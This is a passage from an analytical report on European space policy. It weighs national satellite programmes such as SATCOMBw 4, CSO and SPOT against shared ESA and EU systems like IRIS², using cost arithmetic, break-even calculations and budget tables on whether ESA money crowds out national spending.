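In an invented example, a government relies on a shared imaging satellite and could keep a small one of its own for ten years at a cost of €300m. If the shared satellite failed, emergency purchases and missed warnings would cost the government €2,000m without its own satellite and €500m with it, so *L* is €1,500m. The break-even chance of failure is 300 ÷ 1,500, or 20%. At 10%, the government's own satellite would save €150m on average, which is less than it costs. At 30%, it would save €450m on average, which is more than it costs.

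The fallback may fail at the same time as the shared system, for example because both need the same rocket. A national satellite is also usually useful even when nothing goes wrong, which lowers its net cost. The table adds both factors to the same example.

| Invented case | Net cost | Average loss avoided if the shared system fails | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback always works | €300m | €1,500m | 20% |
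| Fallback works four times in five | €300m | €1,200m | 25% |
| Same, with €200m of everyday benefits | €100m | €1,200m | about 8% |
| Same, with €300m of everyday benefits | zero | €1,200m | 0% |

In the last row, the satellite is worth its cost even if the shared programme is certain to succeed. It still provides some insurance, but the government can justify it without that. A mission is an ordinary complement if the government would want it even with complete confidence in ESA, and a hedge if it makes sense only because ESA might fail or refuse.

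By this test, GRACE, SWOT, SVOM and TanDEM-X are complements. GRACE is the clearest case, because Germany built a successor to it even after ESA's gravity mission had worked. TerraSAR-X is also a complement, because it served a commercial purpose that ESA's satellites did not.

The Italian cargo modules are harder to classify, but they look like a complement to ESA that also gave Italy some insurance. They provided a route to the space station that did not depend on ESA, at a time when ESA's members had not agreed on their own contribution. That route would have been valuable if the Columbus programme had collapsed. But Italy also gained research time and astronaut flights that it would have wanted anyway, and there is no clear evidence that it signed in 1991 because it doubted ESA.

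The test does not suit SPOT, because ESA's members had already refused, so France was not insuring itself against a possible refusal. The hedge was the team at CNES, which could design a satellite and manage its construction without ESA's help. Such a team can be better value than a spare satellite because it covers many projects. If a state takes part in ten shared programmes and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The combined risk may well justify keeping the engineers, even though no single risk would justify a duplicate system.

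Helios, CSO and SAR-Lupe do make sense as hedges, but against reliance on the United States. French planners wanted to depend less on American intelligence, and Germany had found itself dependent on it in Kosovo. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an ally will withhold images in a crisis, but the possible loss is so large that even a small chance could justify the cost. COSMO-SkyMed is partly a hedge of this kind, though its civil uses offset some of its cost.

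ESA had no reconnaissance satellites, so none of these military systems was a hedge against the failure of a shared one. But Soler reports that ESA's new defence mandate of November 2025 includes developing a military-grade reconnaissance network. If ESA builds it, CSO and SARah will have a shared counterpart for the first time, and their governments will have to decide whether the national systems are a hedge against its failure or simply duplicate it.

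Even countries with their own military satellites are not fully independent, because they often need shared rockets to launch them. France had planned to launch its third CSO satellite on a Russian Soyuz from French Guiana. Russia withdrew its rockets in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and the satellite had to wait for Ariane 6 until March 2025. Italy avoided a similar wait in January 2022 by launching a new COSMO-SkyMed satellite on an American Falcon 9 instead of the delayed Vega C, but this meant relying on a foreign company.

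### The seven-state paper of October 2026

In October 2026 a dispute over the European Commission's planned European Space Shield showed how firmly some EU governments want to keep military satellites national. The Commission, the EU's executive, first presented the shield as support for member states. According to European Spaceflight's *EU to Roll Out European Space Shield Initiative in 2026*, it would help them develop national defence capabilities that could work together, for example to track objects in orbit and counter jamming.

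By September 2026 the plans had grown. *Commission plans European space command* (2026), from the French political news site La Lettre, reported that the Commission was pushing for a unified command and considering patrol satellites to protect national ones.

Seven governments, not including Italy, objected in a joint "Reflection Paper", which the same site published on 1 October. La Lettre's *Space Shield* (2026) describes them as resisting the Commission's bid to build its own space defence capabilities. Euronews' *France and Germany lead push to keep military space powers* (2026) adds that they want the shield redesigned around protecting EU space systems. Vesti.az's *В ЕС возник спор вокруг «Европейского космического щита»*, which summarises the Euronews report, lists the seven as Germany, France, Austria, Belgium, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden.

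The seven insist that member states alone are responsible for buying, operating and protecting space systems for security and defence. They complain that the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had still not defined the shield's aims after three workshops in six months. They also want a different name, since "shield" could suggest that the Union is building military forces in space. They accept one role for the Union, coordinating purchases as national programmes grow.

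The paper responds to the Commission, not ESA, so it is not evidence that France and Germany want to do less through ESA. Less than a year earlier, ESA's members had given the agency its first defence mandate. One likely reason states treat the two differently is that they have more control in ESA, where they can stay out of an optional programme, while a Commission programme spends from the common EU budget under EU rules. The disagreement also extends beyond space. Reuters' *European drone wall, other 'flagship' defence projects at risk* (December 2025) reported that some governments regarded large defence projects in general as a matter for themselves and NATO.

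The seven signatories were not against acting together. Hitchens (2026), in *EU deepens collective space security with mutual defense pact*, reports that on 23 September all 27 EU states had approved a framework for joint responses to threats against any member's satellites. That decision gave the Union no new military equipment, which may explain why it passed so soon before the quarrel. Five of the seven also share CSO, a system owned by one country that invites others to join as partners. CSO membership does not fully explain who signed, because Italy, Poland and Greece are also partners and did not sign.

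In January, the Commissioner for Defence and Space, Andrius Kubilius, welcomed national capabilities but told Soler that the Union still had to work out how to make "pan-European systems out of those national assets". France has since offered an answer that leaves the Commission out. La Lettre's *France rallies European space commands* (2026) reports that the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, has set up a forum in which the defence staffs of 30 countries will assess threats and work on joint responses in space.

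## The view that parallel programmes weaken the shared one

A national satellite can be good value for the state that owns it and still harm a shared programme. Critics of parallel systems argue that the state pays again for work it has already helped to fund, splits orders that would be cheaper together, and has less reason to keep the shared system going once its own works. Their clearest current example is military communications, where the European Union is building a satellite network called IRIS² while the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, plan their own, SATCOMBw 4.

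IRIS² (no relation to the French institute IRIS) is an EU programme. In December 2024 the European Commission signed a 12-year concession with SpaceRISE, a group of satellite operators that will build and run the network. According to the law firm CMS, ESA is the contracting authority for some of the technology, and part of the German contribution passes through ESA. The example is therefore about pooling in space generally, and only partly about ESA membership. Every EU member helps pay for IRIS² through the common budget, whether or not its army plans to use it.

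### Two networks in low orbit

Both networks should make European governments less dependent on Starlink, a network of roughly 10,000 small satellites run by the American company SpaceX. Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink. Preuß (2026) writes in the German newspaper *Die Welt* that even a short loss of satellite data causes Ukraine serious trouble with drones and air defence, as happened in October.

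IRIS² will carry government and commercial traffic. When the EU adopted the programme in March 2023, the European Commission promised in *Grünes Licht für IRIS²* that the first services would start in 2024 and the system would be fully operational by 2027. WinFuture's *Sicheres Internet aus dem All* reported in August 2026 that the first launches will come in 2029 at the earliest and that the cost has risen by about €5bn to €15.6bn. The plan has grown from 290 satellites to 348, according to Industriemagazin's *IRIS² gegen die Starlink-Abhängigkeit*.

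The Bundeswehr has so far relied mainly on geostationary satellites, some owned and some leased, for long-distance links. SATCOMBw 4 would add a network in low orbit. Satellites there are much closer to the ground, which reduces signal delay, but each covers a small area and passes quickly, so the network needs many. Euronews (2026) described the project in February as the largest space programme in the Bundeswehr's history. It would connect tanks, ships, aircraft and troops, especially on NATO's eastern flank, where Germany has a permanent brigade in Lithuania. Rheinmetall, OHB and Airbus lead the project.

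SATCOMBw 4 nearly duplicates IRIS², since both networks would give European governments secure links through low orbit. But the German network would be purely military, and a government spokesperson told Reuters that its requirements were "entirely different" from those of IRIS². Outsiders cannot easily check this, because armies keep the details of such requirements secret.

### The Kiel Institute's figures

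On 23 November 2026 the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, a German research institute, published a policy brief against building the two networks side by side. Preuß reports that the institute estimates the cost per satellite at about €1.2m for Starlink, about €33m for IRIS² and between €40m and €100m for SATCOMBw 4. Germany pays for both European networks, because it also contributes €2.5bn to €3bn to IRIS² through the EU budget and ESA.

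The range for SATCOMBw 4 follows from a total cost of €8bn to €10bn and a network of 100 to 200 satellites:

€8bn ÷ 200 satellites = €40m each

€10bn ÷ 100 satellites = €100m each

Neither of these outer limits is very likely, because one assumes the lowest cost and the largest network, and the other the highest cost and the smallest network. If 100 satellites cost €8bn and 200 cost €10bn, the range narrows to between €50m and €80m per satellite.

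The comparison with Starlink needs more caution. Il Sole 24 Ore's *così l’Europa rischia di pagare due volte per liberarsi dei satelliti Starlink* (2026) summarised the brief as finding that Europe pays at least 30 times as much per satellite as SpaceX. The Kiel figures give a multiple of just under 28 for IRIS² and between 33 and 83 for SATCOMBw 4. But the German figure divides the cost of a whole programme by the number of satellites, while the €1.2m for a Starlink satellite is so low that it probably covers only construction. The satellites also differ in size and purpose.

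The figure of €33m per satellite for IRIS² may be too low. For the 340 satellites the institute assumes, it gives a total of about €11.2bn, close to the programme's old budget. The new budget is €15.6bn for 348 satellites, or about €45m each, which is within the range for SATCOMBw 4.

Estimates of the German network have varied widely. The table compares the Kiel figures with three sets from the press. The first comes from *German military satellite plan fuels EU fragmentation fears*, a Reuters report by Rugamer and Lo Nostro (2026), and the second from Statement's *Germany Wants to Build a Military Satellite Network* (2026). The third combines two reports from November. Telecompaper's *German armed forces plan satellite constellation in low Earth orbit*, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt, gave the number of satellites, and FinanzNachrichten's *Bericht: Bundeswehr-Satellitenprogramm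 kostet 15 Milliarden Euro* (2026) gave the cost.

| Estimate, all from 2026 | Satellites | Cost | Cost per satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugamer and Lo Nostro, March | 100 | €10bn | €100m |
| Statement, July | about 200 | about €10bn | about €50m |
| Kiel Institute, November | 100 to 200 | €8bn to €10bn | €40m to €100m |
| Telecompaper and FinanzNachrichten, November | 600 | €15bn | €25m |

Tax and running costs may explain most of the difference in price, because the €15bn includes value added tax and ten years of operation. At the standard German rate of 19%, a €10bn network would cost €11.9bn with tax. That leaves about €3bn of the €15bn for operation, or roughly €300m a year.

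The rise to 600 satellites is harder to explain. The Bundeswehr may have moved to smaller and cheaper models, since *SatcomBw 4* (Nestler, 2026) already described "several hundred small satellites" in May. The higher number could also include later stages of a network that starts with 200, or replacements for satellites that wear out, as those in low orbit do within several years. It is unlikely to include Germany's planned reconnaissance network, SPOCK-2, because that alone would have about 1,000 satellites (Forrester, 2026, *German army to order 1,200 satellites*).

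If Germany does buy 600 satellites for €15bn, each will cost less than an IRIS² satellite, and the ranking in the Kiel brief will be wrong. The institute's main objection would still apply, because it is about paying for two networks when one might be enough.

### How the second network raises the cost of both

Much of the cost of a satellite network does not depend on its size. Engineers must design and test the satellite, write the software, build the control centres and secure the whole system against intruders, whether the network has 100 satellites or 500. If *F* is this fixed cost, *v* the cost of building and launching one more satellite, and *n* the number of satellites, then:

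total cost = *F* + *v* × *n*

Two separate networks require spending *F* twice, while a shared network requires spending it once, plus an extra sum *A* to adapt the design to the second user's needs. Merging them therefore saves *F* minus *A*.

For a rough illustration using the Kiel range, suppose again that 100 German satellites would cost €8bn and 200 would cost €10bn. The second hundred then cost €2bn, or €20m each, and the fixed cost is €6bn. If IRIS² could meet the Bundeswehr's needs for an extra €1bn, a merger would save €5bn. If it had to add special radios, encryption and control centres for €5bn, the merger would save only €1bn. The real fixed cost could be quite different, but the example shows why the two sides argue so much about requirements. When Berlin says its needs are "entirely different", it is in effect claiming that *A* is large.

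Splitting the order also shortens each production run. The cost of a unit often falls by a steady percentage each time a manufacturer's total output doubles. If that fall is 15%, the last satellite in a joint run of 540 (340 for IRIS² and 200 for Germany) would cost about 10% less than the last in a run of 340, and about 21% less than the last in a run of 200. The German network would gain more from a merger than the shared one because it is smaller.

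The critics are right that splitting the order wastes money, but merging the two networks would not bring Europe near Starlink's costs. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Starlink has 17 times as many satellites as the largest European fleet. On the same assumption, a joint run of 10,000 would cut the cost of a €33m satellite only to about €15m, still more than ten times the Kiel figure for Starlink. Most of the remaining gap must come from other causes, such as simpler satellites, SpaceX's use of its own rockets and differences in how each side counts its costs.

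Rugamer and Lo Nostro report that Italy is also in the early stages of studying its own low-orbit network for military and civilian use. If Italy built it, Italian taxpayers would help pay the fixed costs of IRIS² and also pay those of a national system, as German taxpayers would.

### Terminals and the willingness to pay

Soldiers reach a satellite through a terminal, the radio and antenna on a vehicle, ship or aircraft. A terminal built for one network may not work with another that uses different frequencies, signals or encryption. A German brigade in Lithuania could then be unable to use IRIS² when its own network fails, and an allied unit beside it could be unable to borrow German capacity.

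The Kiel Institute expects this division to last for decades once the Bundeswehr has bought its terminals and built the interfaces around them. That seems likely, because armies keep vehicles and ships for a long time and refitting thousands of them is slow and expensive. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, the German politician who chairs the European Parliament's security and defence committee, made a similar objection in March, telling Reuters that parallel systems could lead to "fragmented standards" and less strategic effect for more money. She said the decisive point was whether Germany's network would be compatible and connected with the European one, and she did not ask Germany to give up its own. Common technical standards could therefore answer much of this objection without a merger.

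Critics also worry about future funding for IRIS². A government with a working national network has less to lose if the shared one runs late or shrinks, so it may resist the next cost increase. Grosswald's *Satellite duplication, factory conversion* (March 2026) applies this to the military part of IRIS². It argues that Germany could have its own satellites in orbit before the first IRIS² launch if it awards the contract without a competition. Germany would then have much less political reason to fund that part of IRIS².

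There is little sign so far that Germany's plan for its own network has weakened IRIS². The IRIS² budget rose by almost half in 2026, when the German plan was already public, and SpaceRISE's partners placed large satellite orders in August and September. Germany is still paying its share. But a state that intends to rely on its own network is unlikely to cut support for the shared one before its own exists, so these facts are weak evidence of how Germany will act in the 2030s.

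The sums partly support the worry. Germany would spend €8bn to €10bn on SATCOMBw 4, about three to four times as much as it contributes to IRIS². If it put that money into the shared network instead, the IRIS² budget would grow by more than half.

### Are states hedging against IRIS²?

Some critics see national networks as a sign that states lack faith in the shared one. In *Only a Fully Backed IRIS² Can Deliver Europe's Sovereign Alternative to Starlink*, a July 2026 policy brief, Convertini writes that Europe is building a shared constellation "while quietly hedging with national ones". Her examples are Germany's SATCOMBw programme and France's Syracuse IV military satellites. She argues that splitting money, factories and rocket launches between national systems will keep IRIS² too small to replace Starlink. The states would then still depend on an American company, which they had set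 out to avoid.

If Germany expects IRIS² to disappoint, it could build its own network and put less effort into the shared one, which would then be more likely to disappoint. Smaller states that cannot afford their own network would bear most of the loss.

Convertini does not show, however, that ministers approved these systems because they doubted IRIS². The French case suggests otherwise, since the first Syracuse IV satellite flew in 2021, before the EU had adopted the shared programme. Germany's motives are easier to document. In 2024, with IRIS² already under way, the government said that the Bundeswehr's capabilities did not depend solely on European projects such as IRIS², according to heise online's *Government: Bundeswehr does not need IRIS2 and Starlink satellite networks*. It was examining IRIS² as an additional source of capacity and resilience. On that account, Germany relies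 first on its national system and treats the shared one as the fallback, whereas in an ordinary hedge the national system would be the fallback.

Convertini wants states with military satellite systems to commit to a plan for converging on IRIS². They could keep the satellites they have, but new money would go to the shared network. She would also make access to EU space funding conditional on fitting the design of IRIS². A state could still build a parallel network, but it would lose that funding.

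Her model is Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Governments pooled it, she says, because they accepted that it was too important and expensive to duplicate. But no EU member had a global navigation system of its own to give up, which weakens the comparison. Secure military communications are harder to pool because France, Germany and Italy already have national satellites, along with the officers and firms that run them.

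### Berlin's and industry's replies

The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, bases his case largely on time. In July he called for the network to be finished on schedule and within budget, and said Germany could not risk delays given the security situation, according to Statement. The record of IRIS² supports his case, since its first services are at least five years late and Convertini gives 2032 as the expected date for full operation, five years after the original target.

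Germany's first 40 satellites are due in 2029, the same year as the first IRIS² launches. The national network would be faster mainly in its later stages, since the Bundeswehr wants its low-orbit satellites in service by 2030, an ambitious date for a network whose size is still unclear. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament who works on space and defence, agrees that Europe must speed up but told Reuters that national systems were unlikely to close the gap any sooner.

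The argument about military control is stronger. IRIS² will serve many governments and paying customers, and a private consortium will run it under a concession. In a crisis, several armies might want the same capacity at once, and Germany could not be sure of getting priority. Marco Fuchs, the chief executive of OHB, said that a state with a real military need could not just rent from private companies "and wait to see how the conditions turn out". Fuchs has an obvious interest, since OHB hopes to build the German network. OHB also benefits from the shared network, having signed a contract in August, five months after he spoke, worth nearly €1bn for 18 IRIS² satellite platforms, as hartpunkt's *IRIS²* (2026) reported.

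The German government's concern for control extends well beyond this project, as it showed in October when it joined a paper opposing the Commission's space defence plans. The Commission has not claimed a right to stop the German network. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Reuters that it does not comment on member states' investments, which are a national responsibility, but added that those who invest in IRIS² benefit from shared resources and a larger scale.

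The third argument for a second network is resilience. Rüdiger Lucassen, defence spokesman of the far-right party AfD, said that because an enemy can disrupt or destroy satellites, reserves are "not a waste of money". The research institute SWP, which advises the German government and parliament, also wants Germany and its partners to concentrate on making their satellite systems resilient, partly because European armed forces depend on space far more than Russia's do (*Resilience as a Response to Russian Threats in Space*, 2026). This supports backups in general, which Europe could also build into a single programme, for example with spare satellites and separate control centres.

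The protection a second network gives depends on the threat. A cyberattack on the IRIS² control centres, a faulty software update or the bankruptcy of an operator could leave the German satellites working. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would probably damage both networks, because its radiation spreads through the region where they fly. Preuß cites German press reports that Western intelligence services think Russia could put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit before the end of 2026. Both networks could also be held up waiting for the same European rockets.

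Berlin intends to use SATCOMBw 4 every day, and would count most of its cost as the price of military communications that it needs anyway. The network would be hard to justify as a backup alone. By the formula in the previous section, a fallback costing €10bn against a 20% chance that IRIS² fails would have to avoid a loss of €50bn. The critics disagree with Berlin mainly about how much of its everyday need IRIS² could meet.

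Industrial policy probably plays a part too, though ministers mention it less. In a question to the government, members of the Bundestag complained that German companies would apparently have little or no role in building IRIS² (Bundestag, 2024). This proved too pessimistic, since OHB's contract alone equals a third or more of Germany's contribution. Still, Ahrenhold reports in *Raumfahrt* that a Belgian start-up will build most of the satellites and that Airbus received only a small order. Geographical return offers only limited protection for IRIS², because much of the money comes from the EU, which does not promise each state's industry a matching share. In a national programme, the German government can be much surer that the work goes to German factories.

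### Making the German network part of a common one

The Kiel Institute describes bringing SATCOMBw 4 into a common European system as a realistic option for Germany's contribution, and does not ask Germany to cancel the network. Other countries are already moving in that direction. Poland, Hungary and Spain have put extra money into IRIS², Norway and Iceland are joining, and South Korea is looking into it.

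Germany would still pay for its satellites and could keep control of them. Common interfaces would let German forces use IRIS² and allies use spare German capacity. This would deal with incompatible terminals and give Germany a continuing stake in the shared network. It would save less of the duplicated fixed cost, because Germany would still design and run its own satellites unless it also bought the IRIS² model.

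Partners would need rules for a crisis, above all on whether Germany could withdraw capacity they had come to rely on. The French imaging system CSO suggests such an arrangement can work. Communications are harder to share than images, because several users can receive the same image, while capacity on a busy link serves one user at a time.

In March the German spokesperson said that IRIS² could "complement national initiatives" where appropriate. Under that wording, the two networks could still have common interfaces, but the shared network would supplement the national one. Any German commitment would be easiest to write into the SATCOMBw 4 contract before the companies settle the design.

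The defence ministry aims to complete the contracts by the end of 2026. In late November Preuß said the main award was still expected around the turn of the year, with €2.15bn for the SATCOMBw programme in the 2027 budget. Euronews' *Germany plans €6.7bn space defence package, reports say* (2026) reported further spending on 3 December, but that spending was planned rather than contracted, and the €6.7bn matches none of the estimates for SATCOMBw 4.

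## Whether money for ESA replaces national money

Germany plans to pay for both IRIS² and its own military network, so a shared programme does not always replace a national one. But Germany might have spent more at home without its European commitments, and other countries may behave differently.

A simple rate measures crowding out, the replacement of national money by money paid to ESA:

crowding-out rate = fall in national spending caused by the ESA increase ÷ increase in payments to ESA

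If a state pays ESA €100m more and therefore spends €40m less at home than it otherwise would have, ESA money replaces national money at a rate of 0.4. At a rate of 1, it fully replaces national money. A negative rate means that paying into ESA leads the state to spend more at home as well.

The rate should be close to 1, at least for large civil projects, if shared programmes absorb national ones, and near zero if national programmes supplement ESA. It could be negative, because some ESA missions create work for national programmes. ESA's science programme pays for research satellites, their launch and their operation, while member states develop the instruments, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025). Germany's national programme is therefore paying for a central measuring device on LISA, an ESA gravitational-wave observatory due to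 begin work in 2035. Critics of parallel programmes expect a state to pledge less to ESA as its national programme grows.

### What the budget figures include

Directly comparing an agency's budget with its country's ESA contribution gives the wrong answer for France, because the 2024 CNES budget already included the €864m that France paid to ESA. Adding the two counts that money twice. The defence ministry also pays CNES to manage some military programmes, which creates a similar overlap.

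In *le financement de la recherche spatiale* (2024), the French senator Jean-François Rapin avoided both problems by tracing spending from the state budget. He put French public support for space in 2023 at €3.2bn. ESA received €1,092m of this, and CNES received €680m for its own work plus €128m for research with both civil and military uses. Another €800m came from the defence budget. Most of the rest was France's estimated share of EU space spending.

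Germany's national space spending is easy to overstate because DLR's core grant, €724.7m in 2024, supports the whole research centre, including its work on aviation and energy. The national space programme itself spent €327.3m that year, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Raumfahrtstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2025).

Subscriptions are also a poor guide to yearly payments. Germany pledged €3.48bn in 2022, which would be €1.16bn a year if spread evenly over three years. But opposition members of parliament put the allocations at €1.04bn for 2024, €939m for 2025 and €982m for 2026, in a question printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Pläne der Bundesregierung für den Raumfahrtsektor* (2025). They asked why the sum had fallen just before Germany was due to host the ministerial council, and the government only referred them to the budget process. The gap may be partly because some pledges run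 for longer than three years. At Bremen, for example, members fixed the money for mandatory activities up to 2030.

The measured increase also depends on which prices are used. DLR gives Germany's 2025 pledge as €5.4bn in current prices and €5.1bn in the 2025 prices that ESA uses. The lower figure is 46% above the €3.48bn of 2022, but using the higher one would make the rise 55%.

Governments also fund space separately through the EU, but they cannot say exactly how much they contribute that way. Rapin calculated that space took 1.3% of the EU budget in 2023 and applied that percentage to France's EU payment, which gave €302m. The German government told parliament that it had no such figure because the EU does not tie a member's payments to particular uses. Some EU money passes through ESA and makes up 23.4% of its €8.26bn budget for 2026, while ESA's member states supply about two thirds,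 according to Forrester (2026) in *ESA*.

### Pledges from 2019 to 2025

Total pledges rose from €16.9bn in 2022 to about €22.1bn at the end of the Bremen meeting, a figure ESA later revised to €22.3bn. ESA calculates the increase as 31%, or 17% after inflation, which implies that prices rose by about 12%. The table uses the country figures in Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025) and adjusts each for the same 12% inflation.

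| Contributor | 2022 | 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €3.48bn | €5.07bn | +46% | +30% |
| France | €3.14bn | €3.60bn | +15% | +2% |
| Italy | €3.06bn | €3.46bn | +13% | +1% |
| Spain | €0.92bn | €1.85bn | +101% | +80% |
| United Kingdom | €1.88bn | €1.71bn | −9% | −19% |
| All contributors | €16.9bn | €22.07bn | +31% | +17% |

The three largest funders all pledged more, but the French and Italian increases did little more than match inflation. Germany accounts for about nine tenths of the three countries' combined increase after inflation. A speaker at a hearing on CNES in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, put the French pledge slightly higher, at €3.7bn, which would make France's increase after inflation about 5%. The speaker still called the result a relegation for France, and noted that the government had raised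 the sum at the last moment.

ESA's subscription tables allow a comparison by programme for 2019. The figures below, in millions of euros, come from *Subscription to optional programmes at Space19+* (2019) and *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025). FutureEO is ESA's research programme for Earth observation. Each year's pledges are in that year's prices, and the periods they cover may differ in length.

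| State | Exploration, 2019 | Exploration, 2025 | FutureEO, 2019 | FutureEO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 553 | 885 | 170 | 564 |
| France | 345 | 342 | 50 | 243 |
| Italy | 504 | 835 | 105 | 342 |

France's pledge for exploration stayed flat while its pledge for Earth observation grew almost fivefold. A government can therefore move a lot of money between fields without changing its total much, and a national programme in one field could lose funding even if total national spending did not fall.

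### National civil budgets in France and Germany

The next table compares yearly ESA payments with national civil spending. For France, the national figure is the state's grant to CNES for the agency's own work, excluding research with both civil and military uses. The rounded French figures are calculated from a November 2025 French Senate report, in which the 2026 grant is €76m, or 10%, below the 2024 grant. The rounded German figure assumes that the economy ministry's draft space budget of €1,287m included the whole ESA allocation.

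| State and year | Paid to ESA | National civil programme |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2023 | €1,092m | €680m |
| France, 2024 | €864m | about €760m |
| France, 2026 (draft) | €1,090m | about €680m |
| Germany, 2024 | €1,040m | €327m |
| Germany, 2026 (draft) | €982m | about €305m |

Between 2024 and 2026 France's payment to ESA rises by €226m and the CNES grant falls by €76m. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about a third of the extra money for ESA replaces national money. Such replacement is plausible because the Sénat report treats the ESA contribution as a commitment that France has to honour, which leaves the CNES grant as the part the government can cut.

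Starting from 2023 gives a different result, because both figures were almost the same in 2023 as in 2026. The ESA payment for 2024 was also unusually low. France had built up spare cash at ESA and used it to soften budget cuts, so the balance fell from €663m at the end of 2023 to a forecast €391m at the end of 2025. Much of the later rise in payments may be a return to normal, so a third is probably too high an estimate of lasting crowding out.

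The 2025 cuts show more clearly how a commitment to ESA can hurt a national agency. The budget law took €91m from the French space research budget, and a decree in April cancelled another €94m. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale argued that ESA could use its cash to absorb the cut to its funding, but that CNES was in a different position. CNES had to adopt a plan to adjust its spending, according to a reply to a questionnaire published by the Assemblée nationale (2026).

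France has also protected CNES from a rise in ESA's costs. Rapin reports that when the Ariane 6 rocket went over budget, the government paid part of the extra contribution from its pandemic recovery plan instead of CNES's regular grant. Such a plan is not available every year. The two episodes suggest that crowding out depends heavily on how short of money the government is and whether it can fund the ESA contribution from another source.

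Germany spends much less on its national civil programme than France, in total and relative to its ESA payments. In 2024 Germany spent about 31 cents at home for every euro it paid to ESA, while France spent 62 cents in 2023. BDLI, the German aerospace industry association, complains that the national programme has shrunk by 26% since 2022. According to BDLI's *Weiterentwicklung des Raumfahrtprogramms für Innovation und internationale Kooperation (RIKo)* (2026), the government commissioned its last large national missions between 2010 and 2015. The association wants at least €500m a year, and eventually about €1bn. Its members would receive much of that money, but the fall it describes is consistent with the parliamentary figures.

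Germany roughly fits the absorption view, since it is ESA's largest contributor and has stopped ordering large civil missions of its own. The timing fits less well, because ESA payments and national spending both fell between 2024 and 2026, whereas under crowding out one would rise as the other fell. Germany more than tripled its pledge for Earth observation after 2019, but by then it had already gone several years without ordering a national mission.

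BDLI also offers an explanation that has little to do with ESA. Space projects often run late, so the national programme cannot spend its money in the planned year, and this leads to automatic cuts. ESA pledges cover several years and are better protected. If BDLI is right, Germany could rebuild its national programme by changing its own budget rules, without paying ESA less. The coalition parties promised in 2025 to expand the programme.

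### Military money and the common threat

In September 2025, Pistorius announced a €35bn plan for German military space over five years. That averages €7bn a year, more than 20 times what the national civil programme spent in 2024. Germany's space minister told parliament that her ministry would provide nearly €7.5bn for space over the whole parliamentary term (Bundesregierung, *Aktuelle Stunde „Raumfahrtnation Deutschland“*, 2026). The Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that France has also raised its planned spending on military space, from the €800m a year that Rapin recorded for 2023.

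Germany raised its ESA pledge by 46% at Bremen, two months after Pistorius's announcement, which suggests that national programmes do not draw money away from ESA. The defence ministry contributed about €292m, its first payment into ESA, mainly for rockets and for space safety and security. Military and civil space also compete less directly for money than they used to, because since March 2025 the German constitution has exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the country's borrowing limit.

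The Bertelsmann Stiftung links the growth in both national and ESA spending to the same causes: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, gaps in what European armed forces can do, and doubts about American policy. The parallel growth therefore does not show that pooling stimulates national spending, because a common cause can completely hide crowding out. Suppose a new threat leads a government to plan an extra €100m for national satellites and an extra €50m for ESA, but the finance ministry then cuts the national increase by €20m to help pay for the ESA one. The crowding-out rate is 0.4, yet national spending still rises by €80m and ESA spending by €50m.

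Britain faces much the same threat but cut its pledge. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reports that its share of all contributions fell from 11.2% to 7.7%, by far the largest drop of any country. Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine, raised its pledge from €194m to €731m. Governments evidently respond differently to a shared threat. The British cut would support the critics of parallel programmes only if the money had gone into national satellites, and the ESA figures cannot show whether it did.

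The critics have better evidence in ESA's new resilience programme, which is meant to give governments quick access to detailed satellite images. France, Germany and Italy, which all have their own military imaging satellites, together pledged €40m of the about €167m for the programme's first phase for Earth observation, while Poland alone pledged €55m. The three countries' share was about 24%, compared with about 55% of all ESA pledges. One would expect this from states that already have the service at home.

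The sums are small, however, and ESA kept the programme open for further pledges in 2026. ESA had asked for only €100m for this phase, so the large states' reluctance did not leave it short of money. A larger second phase will be a better test. ESA has planned a further €250m for it, and no state had yet pledged anything towards it at Bremen.

National military orders could also crowd out ESA's work by using up engineers and factory space, even if they take no money from its budget. The Bertelsmann Stiftung assumes German military spending of roughly €5bn a year, less than the €7bn average, and still reports that industry would have to at least double its capacity, which it considers unrealistic. The European space industry has sold only about €8.5bn a year over the past decade and is already short of software and electronics specialists. Aviation Week's *German Companies Mobilize For Local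 Military Space Race* says the German plan has set off an industrial arms race. If ESA has to compete for the same suppliers, its missions may run later and cost more even as its budget grows.

### National projects that run through ESA

Some of the money that governments pay to ESA funds projects that are in effect national. For example, ESA is developing Iride, a group of Italian Earth observation satellites, and ESA's 2026 budget includes money for them. If Italy had built Iride through its own agency, the same spending would count as national. Moving such a project to ESA makes it look as if ESA money has fully replaced national money, although Italy gets the same satellites and has not scaled back its national plans. Italy's ESA pledges are therefore a weak guide to the balance between shared and national work, unless they are compared with what its space agency, ASI, and its defence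 ministry spend each year.

An even clearer case is ESCA+, a part of the resilience programme that only Spain is paying for. ESA's 2025 tables list €325m for it, equal to about a third of the increase in Spain's total pledge since 2022. A good part of that increase may therefore reflect Spain using ESA to manage its own project rather than enthusiasm for pooling.

Belgium does most of its space work through ESA and has no large national programme, but this is weak evidence that ESA crowded one out, because Belgium never had a programme on the French scale to lose. It also pays through ESA for things that Germany buys at home. Under an ESA programme called PRODEX, states fund scientific instruments that their own researchers and companies build. Belgium has committed €730m to it, probably including sums from earlier years, while France, Germany and Italy do not take part. Instruments for the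 same ESA telescope can therefore count as ESA spending if Belgium funds them and as national spending if Germany does.

### How to measure the effect

A convincing test of whether ESA payments replace national spending needs changes in those payments that governments did not choose. Optional subscriptions are unsuitable on their own, because a minister who supports space spending may raise both the subscription and the national budget.

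Mandatory contributions are more promising, since they follow each country's national income. But a country's own growth could also affect its national space budget directly, so researchers would have to use only the changes in its contribution that other countries cause, for example when another member's economy shrinks or a new member joins and the other members' shares shift.

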